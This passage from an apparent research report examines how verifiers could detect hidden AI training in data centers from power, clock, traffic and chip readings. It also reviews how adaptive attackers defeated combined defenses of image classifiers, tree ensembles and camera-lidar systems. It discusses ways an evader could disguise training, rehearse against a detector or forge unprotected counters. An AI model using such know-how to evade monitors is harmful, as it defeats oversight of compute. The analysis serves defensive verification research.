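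This gain comes from using the clock reading to interpret the power meter. The reading would never raise an alarm by itself, because any clock speed is consistent with honest work, so independence between alarms can't explain the gain. Judging each channel by how many disguises it catches alone would therefore undervalue the clock reading.

### Two assumptions about the evader

Kimpson and colleagues lower the bound further, to 0.071 and then 0.059, but both steps depend on assumptions about what the evader does. They also require everything the 0.34 figure requires, including a known clock speed.

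The 0.51 pJ for a hidden operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues ran part of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text using mostly 8-bit arithmetic. In the two versions they tested, each operation used at least 2.53 pJ, about five times as much. If hidden operations always used that much energy, the worst case would fall from 0.34 to 0.071. They don't claim that hidden operations always do, and some useful computation may well use less. The test also ran the model as in inference, so it didn't measure the energy used by a training step.

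Using this assumption alone in the formula for a verifier who doesn't re-run the work lowers the result from 1.16 to about 0.40, almost as far as re-running the work with a known clock. The assumption also affects the matched-energy test, where the hidden operations used 0.54 pJ each, about as little as multiplying zeros. At 2.53 pJ each, the same energy would have been enough for only about 0.09 machine capacities of them, rather than 0.41. The test shows that the meter can miss a large number of operations, but not that an evader could do that much useful work.

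The step to 0.059 assumes that the chip is never cold, because it is busy with declared or hidden work for the whole period. This raises the lowest possible overhead from 62.9 to 73.4 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty. A third measurement, taken directly of the overhead by a trusted on-site sensor, could halve the worst case again, to 0.030.

Over a year, 0.34 machine capacities on one chip amounts to about four months of computation at full speed, and 0.059 to about three weeks. The lower figure might be precise enough for the kind of agreement Baker and colleagues have in mind. But a verifier who gathers information about the declared work can reduce the figure only to 0.34. Reducing it further to 0.059 requires the evader to behave as assumed.

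### Reading the clock from outside

A verifier might learn the clock speed from the chip's own signed readings, from a rule that fixes the speed of every clock in a facility, or from an antenna beside the rack. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these deployable today. The chip's readings would need the same protections as other on-chip telemetry, whereas the verifier would own the antenna.

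The antenna could work because a circuit that switches at a certain frequency also emits radio waves at that frequency and its multiples. The verifier could then look up the voltage for that frequency in the chip's specifications. Baker and colleagues had already suggested electromagnetic measurement as a way to check clock speeds when the verifier doesn't trust the chip's designer. Kimpson and colleagues cite *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that such emissions are measurable. That experiment used a $3 sensor a few millimeters from a GPU's power cable to work out the sequence of layers in a neural network, but it didn't measure the GPU's clock speed.

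Experiments with antennas are less encouraging. *Graphics Peeping Unit* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested six consumer graphics cards and could detect changes in the memory clock from several meters away. But it found hardly any signal from the core clock, which drives the arithmetic units and is the one the verifier needs. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) did pick up a signal at the core clock's standard frequency from an RTX 4090, a newer consumer card, at 25 and 100 centimeters, though it was much weaker than the memory signal.

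The antenna's reading could also be wrong. Under a heavier load, the card's software reported that the core clock had risen from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz. Horvath and colleagues found almost no signal at the higher frequency, and the signal at 2,565 MHz was only slightly weaker than before. They suggest that the clock was jumping between the two. A verifier who relied on the antenna might have assumed that the clock stayed at the lower speed, and so inferred the wrong voltage. Metal shielding would block the signal, and in a data center the verifier would also have to separate one chip's signal from those of its neighbors.

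Kimpson and colleagues therefore give no figure for what a clock reading alone would add. They couldn't measure the effect of voltage either, because the cluster they used didn't let them set the clock.

### From one chip to a data center

All the measurements come from A100s on a single cluster, most of them from one chip. The formula should apply to other chips, but the values of $s$, $b$ and $\gamma$ would change. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating. A real verifier would need an external instrument, such as the current probe that Kimpson used to check what kind of work a GPU was doing. A meter on the supply line would also record cooling and power conversion losses, which would make the overhead less certain and raise the bound.

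There is no bound yet for a whole facility. When many chips share one meter, the operator decides how to spread the declared work among them. It could keep some fully busy and others nearly idle, or give every chip the share that leaves the most room for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to calculate the worst case across these arrangements.

The bound also uses only the total energy over a period, not the shape of the power trace, which includes the rhythm that a detector of training would look for. Chips can't change their power or clock speed in arbitrary ways, so the full trace probably rules out some workloads that are consistent with the total. Kimpson and colleagues expect that temperature, electromagnetic emissions and separate readings from each power supply line could also narrow the bound, but leave these to future work. Their calculation doesn't include network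 traffic.

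## Why combined defenses of image classifiers failed together

A second measurement may lose much of its value once an evader plans for it. Researchers have tested this many times on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, by combining several imperfect defenses and having an informed attacker try to get past all of them at once. The results are the main reason to doubt that combining signals makes training much harder to disguise.

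### Adversarial examples and adaptive attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. Faint changes to a picture of a handwritten 2 can make a classifier label it a 6, although a person still sees a 2. A common measure of the change is distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion corresponds roughly to the cost of disguising AI training.

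Results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. A static attacker is unaware of the defense and reuses an existing method. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker may adapt again, so the attacker always moves last.

### Three combinations that failed

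The objection that weak defenses stay weak in combination goes back to He, Wei and colleagues (2017), who attacked three combined defenses in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They drew 100 random test pictures from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten categories). They kept the pictures that the classifier labeled correctly, then tried to make it mislabel them, with full knowledge of the classifier and its defenses.

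Two of the combinations had parts chosen to complement each other. Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer shades and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. Reducing the shades removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few, so together they should cover both main kinds of alteration. Against static attackers, the detector had correctly classified 99.74% of pictures in a test set of half genuine and half altered pictures. The other combination pairs one general classifier with up to 20 specialists, each of which distinguishes only certain digits, and flags a picture as suspicious if their combined confidence is low.

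For the third combination, He and colleagues put together three existing detectors that nobody had designed to work together. One examines the picture, another examines the classifier's inner layers, and the third, a density detector, checks whether the classifier's final hidden layer responds as it usually does to genuine pictures. The combination follows the any-alarm rule, so an altered picture has to get past all three.

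| Combination | Pictures | Distortion, no defense | Distortion, strongest component | Distortion, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| General classifier with specialists | Digits | 3.65 | Not given | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | Photographs | 0.11 | Not given | 0.18 |

Warren He and colleagues fooled both combinations of defenses that were designed to work together, with every picture they tried. For the combination of three detectors, they report how much the pictures were altered but not how often the attack succeeded. The altered photographs that got past feature squeezing had a lower average suspicion score than genuine ones, 0.168 against 0.225.

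On digits, fooling the squeezing combination took 23% more distortion than fooling its strongest component. On photographs, it took less distortion than fooling the reduced shades alone. The attack on the reduced shades must have missed better solutions, because a picture that gets past the whole detector will generally also get past that component. Each figure in the table is the smallest distortion the attackers found, and a better attack might need less.

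The digits also show that whether a defense failed depends on the standard used. Feature squeezing raised the distortion needed to fool the classifier to about 3.4 times the undefended level, but He and colleagues still count it as beaten because they consider that distortion very small. A distortion of 4.76, spread evenly over a 784-pixel digit, shifts each pixel by about a sixth of the range from black to white, which a person might well notice. On the photographs, the shift was about 1% of the range and practically invisible.

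To find out why combining the three detectors helped so little, He and colleagues made images to fool one detector and tested them on the other two.

| Built to fool | Fooled picture detector | Fooled inner-layer detector | Fooled density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector was nearly useless as a backup because it missed over 90% of the pictures that fooled either of the others. When detectors miss the same pictures, multiplying their miss rates makes the combined miss rate look too low. But the picture detector and the inner-layer detector each caught about half of what fooled the other, so shared weaknesses explain only part of the failure, and the rest comes from how the attackers searched for pictures that would fool the detectors.

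### One search against every component

He and colleagues did not have to defeat the components one after another. In general form, they gave a computer a single quantity to minimize:

$$\|x' - x\|^2 + c \sum_j J_j(x')$$

$x$ is the genuine picture and $x'$ the altered one, so the first term is the squared distortion. $J_j$ is a penalty that stays high until the altered picture gets past component $j$, and $c$ sets how much the penalties count relative to the distortion. The search starts from the genuine picture and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that lowers the total. For the three detectors, He and colleagues used the strongest alarm in place of the sum. For feature squeezing, they left the shade-reduction step out of the search because it gives no usable direction. Checking the resulting pictures against that step afterward was enough to find ones that beat the combined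 defense.

An extra component adds a term to the attacker's search and slows it down, but protects the classifier only if no picture with low distortion satisfies every term. As with disguising AI training, getting past all the components is at least as hard as getting past the hardest one. How much harder it is depends on whether the components require compatible changes.

A simplified case shows the range. Suppose each of two defenses fails once the picture has moved a distance of 1 in a particular direction, and the two directions are at an angle $\theta$. The smallest change that defeats both then has length

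$$\frac{1}{\cos(\theta/2)}$$

| Angle between the directions | Distortion that defeats both |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 90° | 1.41 |
| 150° | 3.86 |
| 180° | No change works |

When the changes that fool two defenses are at 90° to each other, an attacker needs only 41% more distortion to fool both than to fool one. Testing each defense on pictures built to fool the other would miss this. Those pictures make no progress against the second defense, so the two would seem to cover each other's weaknesses perfectly. Combining defenses forces an attacker to add much more distortion only when a change that defeats one defense strengthens the other. Pictures have hundreds or thousands of pixels that can change separately, so an attacker has many ways to avoid such conflicts.

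By the same geometry, however, if $n$ defenses require changes at right angles to each other, defeating them all takes $\sqrt{n}$ times the distortion needed to defeat one, or about 8.5 times for 72 defenses. Many dissimilar weak defenses might therefore add up to a strong one.

### Seventy-two weak defenses

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) make that case in *ATHENA*. An earlier version was titled *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, a direct reply to He and colleagues. Meng, Su and colleagues objected that the earlier combinations contained fewer than three weak defenses. This objection overlooks the three detectors and the specialists, but none of the earlier combinations was as varied as those in *ATHENA*.

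Each weak defense in Athena changes the picture in one way, such as rotating, shifting or compressing it, or adding noise. It then passes the result to a classifier trained on pictures changed the same way. Athena takes a vote among the classifiers or averages their outputs. The change should disrupt the pixels an attacker has chosen, and different changes should disrupt different attacks. Meng and colleagues built 72 such defenses for digits and 22 for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

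The ensemble often worked very well against attackers who didn't know about it. In the best case on images of digits, it raised accuracy from 3.43% to 98.56%. No version of the ensemble exceeded 50% accuracy against the strongest setting of another attack, but that setting heavily distorted the pictures.

The strongest attacker in these tests knew the whole ensemble, including every transformation, every classifier and the voting rule. On digits, this attacker reduced the accuracy of the majority vote from 99.44% to 6%. On photographs, the attacker fooled the vote 7.4% of the time when Meng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 5% of the picture's overall magnitude. When they allowed up to 27.5%, the attacker succeeded 71.8% of the time, and each altered picture fooled an average of 18 of the 22 weak defenses.

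Meng and colleagues emphasize that the strongest altered pictures were slow to make and visibly distorted. Each photograph took 34 seconds and each digit about ten minutes. An additional detector caught 89.8% of the altered digits, but the attacker made no attempt to evade it. The same density detector had been the weakest of the three in He and colleagues' tests.

The attacker also made poor use of what they knew. They picked one weak defense, altered the picture with a simple one-step attack until that defense failed, then moved on to another, so the changes accumulated. He et al. had warned that this one-step attack can fail where a more thorough search succeeds. A joint search looks for one small change that defeats many defenses at once, so the large distortions in this test may reflect an inefficient attack more than a strong defense.

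Meng and colleagues tried a second attack that averaged its objective over all the weak defenses the attacker knew. It succeeded more often as the attacker knew more of them, without needing larger changes to the pictures, although each picture took longer to compute. The joint-search explanation predicts this pattern. Athena is good evidence that variety helps against attackers who don't know the defense and slows down those who do, but it doesn't show that an informed attacker needs a large distortion.

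### Evaluations that understate the attacker

By 2020, designers were testing nearly all new defenses in some way against an adaptive attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, including three ensembles, and got past all 13, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had used.

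One ensemble's designers trained its classifiers to disagree about the less likely categories, so that an attack on one would be less likely to work on the others. They reported 48% accuracy on altered photographs. Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' code and changed it only to search more thoroughly for alterations that would fool the ensemble.

| Attack on the same ensemble | Accuracy left |
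|---|---|
| Designers' evaluation, 10 search steps | 48% |
| Larger steps | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different search method added | 5% |
| That method repeated on the remaining pictures | 0% |

The defense was the same in every row, but a verifier who had seen only the first would have concluded that diversity protected nearly half the pictures.

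The second ensemble gave each member a slightly different task, so that their joint answer could correct individual errors. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5%. The original evaluation had missed nearby adversarial examples because of gradient masking, in which some arithmetic in the defense obscured which way to change each pixel and the search stalled. They found these examples by leaving that arithmetic out of the search. The third ensemble took a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. A search against the average of the three, instead of their vote, reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

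Randomness can create the same false impression. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes an ensemble that picks at random from diverse models. The ensemble resisted a standard attack that ignored the randomness, but under a stronger one its accuracy fell slightly below its members' average.

A more recent defense combined copies of a picture at several resolutions with the outputs of several layers of the classifier. Against a standard set of strong attacks, it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues reduced these figures to 11% and 14% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). The rule that merged the outputs hid which changes to a picture would fool the classifier, so they altered pictures to fool a simple average of the outputs, then used those pictures against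 the real defense.

The attackers also made a programming error, which allowed changes ten times larger than the agreed limit in the first version of their report. One of the defense's designers discovered it. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version, which also includes results from a second team that had evaluated the defense separately. The second team's results matter because Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the evaluations by He, Tramèr, Zhang and their colleagues, so those three evaluations are less independent than they may appear.

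### What the failures establish

Each of these evaluations shows that a particular combination failed against an attacker who knew how it worked. They don't show that every combination of weak defenses must fail, though people often infer this. He et al. conclude only that combining weak defenses doesn't automatically make a system more robust, and they advise designers to choose components that cover each other's weaknesses. Tramèr et al. allow that some version of the techniques they defeated may still help.

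Randomized smoothing is a counterexample. It adds random noise to a picture many times, perhaps 1,000, and combines the classifier's answers. Zhang and colleagues list it as one of three approaches that have held up, along with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples, and methods that compute a guaranteed minimum level of robustness. Randomized smoothing is an ensemble in the sense that it combines many predictions, but they all come from one model. Its strength comes from a mathematical guarantee that holds with high probability for changes up to a certain size, however the attacker searches.

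The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. In Meng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, randomized smoothing had an error rate of 57–65% whatever the attack, and it did worse than an undefended classifier on unaltered images. A monitor with a comparable weakness would wrongly flag a lot of permitted work or miss a lot of undisguised training.

Still, Zhang and colleagues write that every defense without a guarantee, except adversarial training, has been broken. A verifier should probably expect a new combination without a guarantee to fail too, until capable attackers have tried hard to defeat it as a whole.

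Research in other fields since 2025 hasn't changed this conclusion. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) repeats the argument that an attacker must deceive a majority of an ensemble's members, but cites an experiment in which altered texts built for one classifier fooled two others 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) covers programs that look for attacks in network traffic. On its robustness index, single models averaged 0.68, ensembles 0.74 and single models with adversarial training 0.80, and an ensemble with adversarial training did best. But the attackers built their examples against other models and never searched for ones that fooled the ensemble itself. Combining models clearly helps against such attackers, but there is still no good evidence that diversity alone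 stops an attacker who targets the whole combination.

### Forests of decision trees

Most of the defenses discussed so far use neural networks, but Rahman and Tajdari detect hidden training with random forests, as do Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson's detector, which learns only from declared work, also relies partly on an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that flags unusual readings. A forest itself combines many weak classifiers, so how well it resists an attacker matters even to a verifier with a single channel.

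Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to calculate the smallest change to an input that makes a set of decision trees misjudge it. They translated the trees' yes-or-no tests into constraints and solved them with an optimization program. Because the answer is exact, a defense can't appear strong just because the search for an attack was weak. The calculation would take impossibly long for some sets of trees, but it didn't for the ordinary ones they tested.

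Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven kinds of classifier on telling a handwritten 2 from a 6. A random forest of 80 trees misclassified only 0.20% of test pictures. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, misclassified 0.25%. Yet these two were the easiest to fool, whether the researchers counted the altered pixels or measured the size of the change in any of three other ways. One likely reason is that each test in a tree compares a single pixel with a threshold, so a tiny change across the threshold can send the picture down a different branch.

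Kantchelian and colleagues then added altered pictures to the training data in each of 1,000 rounds, more than 11 million in all, with up to 28 pixels altered in each picture. The resulting model was harder to fool by altering a few pixels than any of the original seven, but by the other three measures it became easier to fool than before. Retraining a workload detector on known disguises could have a similar side effect, though Rahman and Tajdari's detector became better at recognizing held-out disguises after retraining.

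A recent experiment found nearly the opposite result on robustness. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained detectors to find attacks in network traffic using 82 measurements of each connection, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The attacker could change 42 of the measurements, typically by up to a factor of about two. Zaro used the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues to prove that such changes could get at most 0.2% of known attacks past a forest of 100 decision trees. With changes of up to about a factor of five, the limit was 1.2%.

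Zaro suggests, but did not check, that the forest may have resisted because many of its tests use measurements the attacker can't control. In the digit experiment, by contrast, the attacker could change every pixel. If so, a forest's robustness depends less on how many trees it has than on which measurements an evader can physically change.

Zaro also found that most of the altered records were internally inconsistent, for example because the data rate no longer matched the amount of data and the duration. Versions of the attacks that kept these quantities consistent worked about as well as the originals. One neural network caught 18.7% of the heavily altered attacks and 20.7% of the consistent ones.

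The forest did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of attack. When Zaro left one family of attacks at a time out of the training data, the forest caught an average of 76.2% of that family. Boosted trees had been just as robust to altered versions of known attacks, but they caught only 40.2%. The forest's results were also unstable. In five repetitions on different random samples of the data, it caught 81–85% of unfamiliar port scans (probes for open connections) twice and 23–26% three times. On a second collection of traffic, its average on unfamiliar families was 83.3%.

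A verifier therefore needs to test a forest on both altered versions of known disguises and new kinds of disguise. The held-out tests by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp already cover new kinds. None of the studies of hidden training calculates exactly how far an evader has to shift the readings of a known disguise to escape detection, although the method for doing so has existed for a decade and works on random forests. Repeating the calculation with a second channel's readings added would show how much further the evader has to shift them.

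## Whether those failures carry over to monitoring a data center

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can change each number in the image separately, as long as the picture still looks right to a person. A small color photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 such numbers. An operator who hides training chooses a program, and running it determines the power draw, the network traffic and the chip's own readings all at once, so the operator can't set power readings one by one.

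The joint attacks on combined image defenses relied on this freedom. A program that trains a model can produce only some combinations of readings, and perhaps none of them would evade detection on every channel.

### Changing the readings and changing the work

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally distinguishes feature-space attacks from problem-space attacks. Features are the numbers a detector calculates from an object, such as a program or a document. In a feature-space attack, the attacker changes those numbers directly, while in a problem-space attack, the attacker changes the object itself and the detector calculates new features from the result.

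Changing a real object rarely produces exactly the features the attacker wanted. If $\varphi(z)$ stands for the features of an object $z$, and $T(z)$ for the altered object, then

$$\varphi(T(z)) = \varphi(z) + \delta + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the intended change and $\eta$ contains the side effects. For hidden training, $z$ is the training run and $\varphi$ turns it into readings on every channel. Slowing a chip to lower its power draw, for example, also lengthens each training step, so the timing of the traffic changes too. Side effects can help the attacker or give the attack away, and Pierazzi and colleagues point out that the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

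They also list four constraints that a real altered object has to satisfy, and applied them to Android malware, among other things. These constraints have fairly clear counterparts in hidden training.

| Constraint | Altered Android malware | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | Adding code | Programs that the chips can run |
| Preserved function | Still does its harm | Still produces a useful model |
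| Plausibility | Passes for an ordinary app | Passes for work that the operator might declare |
| Robustness to processing | Survives tools that remove unused code | Survives averaging and filtering of the readings |

Producing a useful model is probably the most demanding of these. Diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise to detect in both main experiments, but it trains only a small add-on. Gargiulo and Kulp leave to future work whether a disguise could keep the full flexibility of ordinary training and still be hard to detect.

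Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack, which alters the object itself, can exist only if some allowed change to the object's features would fool the detector. The attack is certain to exist if the attacker can also produce any allowed feature change by altering the object. Image attackers can do this because they can set every pixel, but an evader who has to run a real workload can't. The failures of combined image defenses therefore come from the setting that favors the attacker most.

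The first result could be useful to a verifier. Suppose an exact calculation, like the one Kantchelian and colleagues made for decision trees, showed that no readings within a certain distance of a known disguise would get past the monitor. Then no real workload with readings in that range would either. The calculation would also cover readings that no chip could produce, so the evader's actual task could only be harder.

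However, constraints on the attacker don't make a detector safe. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a detector that checks Android apps for features such as permissions and web addresses. They copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones until the detector classified the result as harmless. This worked on every app their software could process without errors, usually within minutes. It also worked against a version of the detector designed to resist such changes, although they had to alter more features.

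The attack worked so well partly because the detector examined apps without running them. The copied code changed the features but never ran, so it couldn't interfere with the malware. A power meter registers only work that a chip does. An evader who adds permitted work as camouflage has to use chip time on it, and the energy used for training is still part of the total.

None of this helps if the operator can forge the readings. Unprotected on-chip counters give the operator even more freedom than an image attacker has, because a forged reading doesn't have to resemble the true one. When the verifier owns the instrument, the operator has to change the workload itself, which slows training. The image results therefore apply fully to unprotected counters but only partly to a secure probe.

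### Rehearsal and repetition

The evader also has advantages that an image attacker lacks. Evaluations of image defenses measure the share of pictures an attacker can get misclassified, and the attacker usually has to find a new change for each picture. An evader needs only one disguise that works for one training run, and can then use it for months. An evader who has the same kind of chips and a copy of the detector can also test disguises beforehand until one gets past it.

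An operator could run 2,000 five-minute rehearsals of a disguise on one chip in about a week, or on 100 chips in less than two hours. Rehearsing the power draw and traffic of a whole facility, however, requires a cluster of similar size. Failed rehearsals could set off alarms if the verifier monitors that cluster, and if nobody monitors it, the operator could train there without a disguise. Facility-level channels may therefore be harder to rehearse against than a single chip's counters.

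A long run helps the verifier too, who can add up alarms over many windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, permitted work would set off about 86 alarms in the 8,640 five-minute windows of a 30-day run. A disguise that raised the rate only to 2% would set off about 173. If the windows were independent, chance would rarely shift the total by more than about 30, so the excess would be obvious. They aren't independent, and the normal rate changes with the customers' work, so the verifier would need a reliable baseline. Still, a disguise has to be much better to go undetected for months than to pass one test.

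### Physically different sensors

The classifiers in the combined image defenses all worked from the same picture. A power meter and a network tap measure different physical effects, so they might be harder to fool together. Nobody has tested this on AI chips, but researchers have tested something similar on self-driving cars. Many of these cars combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Cameras record color and texture, while lidar records shape, so a sticker can fool a camera-based detector but barely affects the lidar data. Designers therefore regarded the combination as a defense, assuming that nobody would attack both sensors at once.

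Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that this assumption can fail. They altered the shapes of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, because shape affects both the camera image and the lidar data. They had full knowledge of the detectors and added the altered objects digitally to recorded driving scenes. For every type of object and pair of camera and lidar detectors they tried, both detectors missed the object in at least 91% of scenes, so acting on an alarm from either one would not have helped.

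They also 3D-printed an altered cone in miniature, and both detectors missed it in 18 of 20 positions. Their full-size physical test covered only the lidar.

The two sensors failed together because one property of the object affected both. In hidden training, the size of the weight update and the amount of training done per hour could have the same effect, since both probably affect every channel. But a traffic cone is much easier to alter than a training run. In the attack, the cone only has to stand in the road, and it can still do that after each point on its surface is moved by about 3 cm.

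The success of Cao and colleagues' attack depended heavily on how they searched for the shape. Against one pair of detectors, random changes of similar size to the same cone succeeded in 8% of scenes, and a trial-and-error search succeeded in 9% after 2,000 attempts per scene. The full method succeeded in every scene because it calculated which changes in shape would make both detectors less likely to find the cone. That calculation required a mathematical approximation of how each sensor and its software respond to shape. An evader would need a similar model of how changes to a training program affect power, traffic and the chip's counters. Nobody appears to have published one, but an operator with its own chips and instruments could collect the data to build it.

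Adding a third kind of sensor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used one object to attack camera, lidar and radar together. There is little other research. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars and found that only a few dealt with combined sensors.

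An attacker who can write directly to several inputs doesn't need a special object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) digitally inserted pictures of cars and pedestrians, along with matching lidar points, into 400 recorded scenes. The detection system reported the nonexistent object in 85.5% of those scenes. They built no equipment to do this on a road, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on real cars. Digital insertion is closer to what an operator could do with unprotected counters, by replaying consistent readings from a real permitted job.

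### When altering one sensor is enough

Cao and colleagues had to fool two separate detectors, but some ways of combining sensors make the attacker's task easier. Khan and colleagues distinguish late fusion, which combines the results of separate detectors, from early fusion, which combines the sensors' data before detection. Separate alarms for power and traffic would be late fusion. Rahman and Tajdari's detector is closer to early fusion, since one random forest uses all nine readings.

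Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six models that combine camera and lidar data at an early stage. They altered only the camera images, although lidar usually contributes more to such models. When they attached a pattern to a target object, the models' average confidence that the object was there fell from 0.728 to 0.156. A separate detector using only the unchanged lidar data would have performed as before.

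Fusion helped a little in this test, with confidence falling by 79% on average, compared with 90% for a model that used only cameras. But in a second test, with a pattern on the road instead of on the object, fusion made some models more vulnerable. The camera-only model scored about 0.51 on a standard measure of accuracy with or without the pattern. Four of the six fusion models were also unaffected, but one of the other two fell from 0.824 to 0.353. How a model combined its sensors therefore mattered at least as much as having a second sensor.

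In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested a model that located cars using a camera image, a lidar depth map and a second depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. They altered one input at a time, with full knowledge of the model, and measured how well the unaltered sensors would have done without the altered one. The table gives average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy.

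| Altered input | Ordinary fusion | Model using only the other two inputs | Fusion with a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | – | 90.6% |
| Camera image | 14.3% | 90.4% | 85.1% |
| Lidar depth map | 1.6% | 93.2% | 87.8% |
| Stereo depth map | 3.6% | 92.8% | 89.8% |

The two unaltered inputs contained nearly all the information needed to find the cars, but the ordinary model still failed almost completely. Averaging the outputs of three separate models did no better, scoring 3–13%.

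An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three channels each produce a suspicion score, and a training run scores 4 on all of them. One monitor raises an alarm if any score exceeds 3, and another raises an alarm if the scores add up to more than 5. The evader then pushes the first channel's score down to −10. The total falls to −2, so the second monitor no longer raises an alarm, but the first still does because the other two scores are 4. If the verifier had treated any score below −2 as −2, the total would have been 6 and both monitors would have raised an alarm.

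Adding scores was the better rule for a disguise that left a faint trace on every channel, but it is the worse rule here because one extremely low score can cancel out strong evidence from the other channels. A verifier could limit how much any one channel can lower the total and also keep a few separate alarms.

Relying too heavily on one sensor has a similar effect. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) explains that a model may come to rely most on whichever input best separates its training examples, even if an attacker can easily alter it. Changing that input alone may then be enough to fool the model.

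Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, found signs of such a preference in five models that combine a camera with radar. Heavily blurring the camera image reduced the accuracy of the two object-detection models by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points reduced it by only about 3%. Blurring and missing points aren't equally severe, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But Zhou and colleagues explain that these models depend mainly on the camera and filter out much of the radar data. As a result, incorrect radar data does little harm, but radar can't make up for a bad camera image either.

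A training detector could develop the same weakness. If most of its examples are undisguised, it may rely on whichever channel separates ordinary training from inference most clearly, even if an evader could easily alter that channel. A random forest has some protection because its trees only compare features with thresholds. An extreme value therefore counts no more than one just past the threshold. But many of the trees may use the same reading. A verifier could test for this weakness by altering one channel's readings at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did with car sensors, and measuring how much training the detector then misses.

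Yang and colleagues' consistency check is a more direct remedy. An extra neural network compares the inputs and leaves out the one that doesn't match the others. It restored most of the lost accuracy even though the attackers knew how it worked. But the attackers altered only one input at a time. The stereo depth map comes from camera images, so a real change to the scene would probably affect two of the three inputs.

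The check also worked less well when the inputs had less in common. It wrongly reported an altered input in about 4% of unaltered cases on the driving data, and in about 33% on kitchen videos, where the inputs were pictures, motion and sound. Channels that measure very different things may therefore be hard to check against each other, even if they are hard to fool together.

### The part of the objection that survives

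An informed evader can still try to optimize one workload to get past every channel of a combined monitor at once. The traffic cone is good evidence that using physically different sensors doesn't rule this out. Testers should therefore design disguises against the whole monitor and check that the disguised runs still produce a usable model.

The attacks that defeated combined image defenses relied on the attacker being able to easily make small changes to every input. That assumption doesn't carry over to a data center if the operator can't forge the readings. Even a small change to the power, traffic and chip readings might require a much slower training run, or no real run might produce it. How hard it is to disguise training depends on how much speed and learning the evader would lose, so the small distortions that worked on images are a poor guide to it.

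## Whether hiding one signal disturbs the others

A change that hides training on one channel usually alters the others too. It may make them look less like permitted work, and a verifier monitoring several channels could then detect the disguise from the mismatch. But the change may instead weaken the signs of training on every channel, and then the extra channels help the verifier much less.

### Combinations that no permitted work produces

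A cross-signal check tests whether the readings from several channels fit together, as well as whether each looks normal alone. For example, suppose a data center permits two jobs. One draws 600 W per chip and moves 5 GB/s between chips, and the other draws 350 W and moves 40 GB/s. A suspect job that draws 600 W and moves 40 GB/s wouldn't trigger separate alarms for power and traffic, because each figure occurs in permitted work. Adding up the two suspicion scores wouldn't help either. A cross-signal check could catch the job because no permitted job produces both figures at once.

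The simplest way to run the check is to predict one reading from another. A straight line through the two permitted jobs gives

$$\text{expected power} = 636 - 7.14 \times \text{traffic}$$

in watts and GB/s. At 40 GB/s it predicts 350 W, and the suspect job draws 250 W more. If permitted jobs typically stray from the line by 30 W, that gap is about eight times the usual error. Mixing the two permitted jobs can't explain it, because the average readings of any mixture lie on the line. A third permitted job with high power and heavy traffic could explain it, so the check depends on knowing the full range of permitted work.

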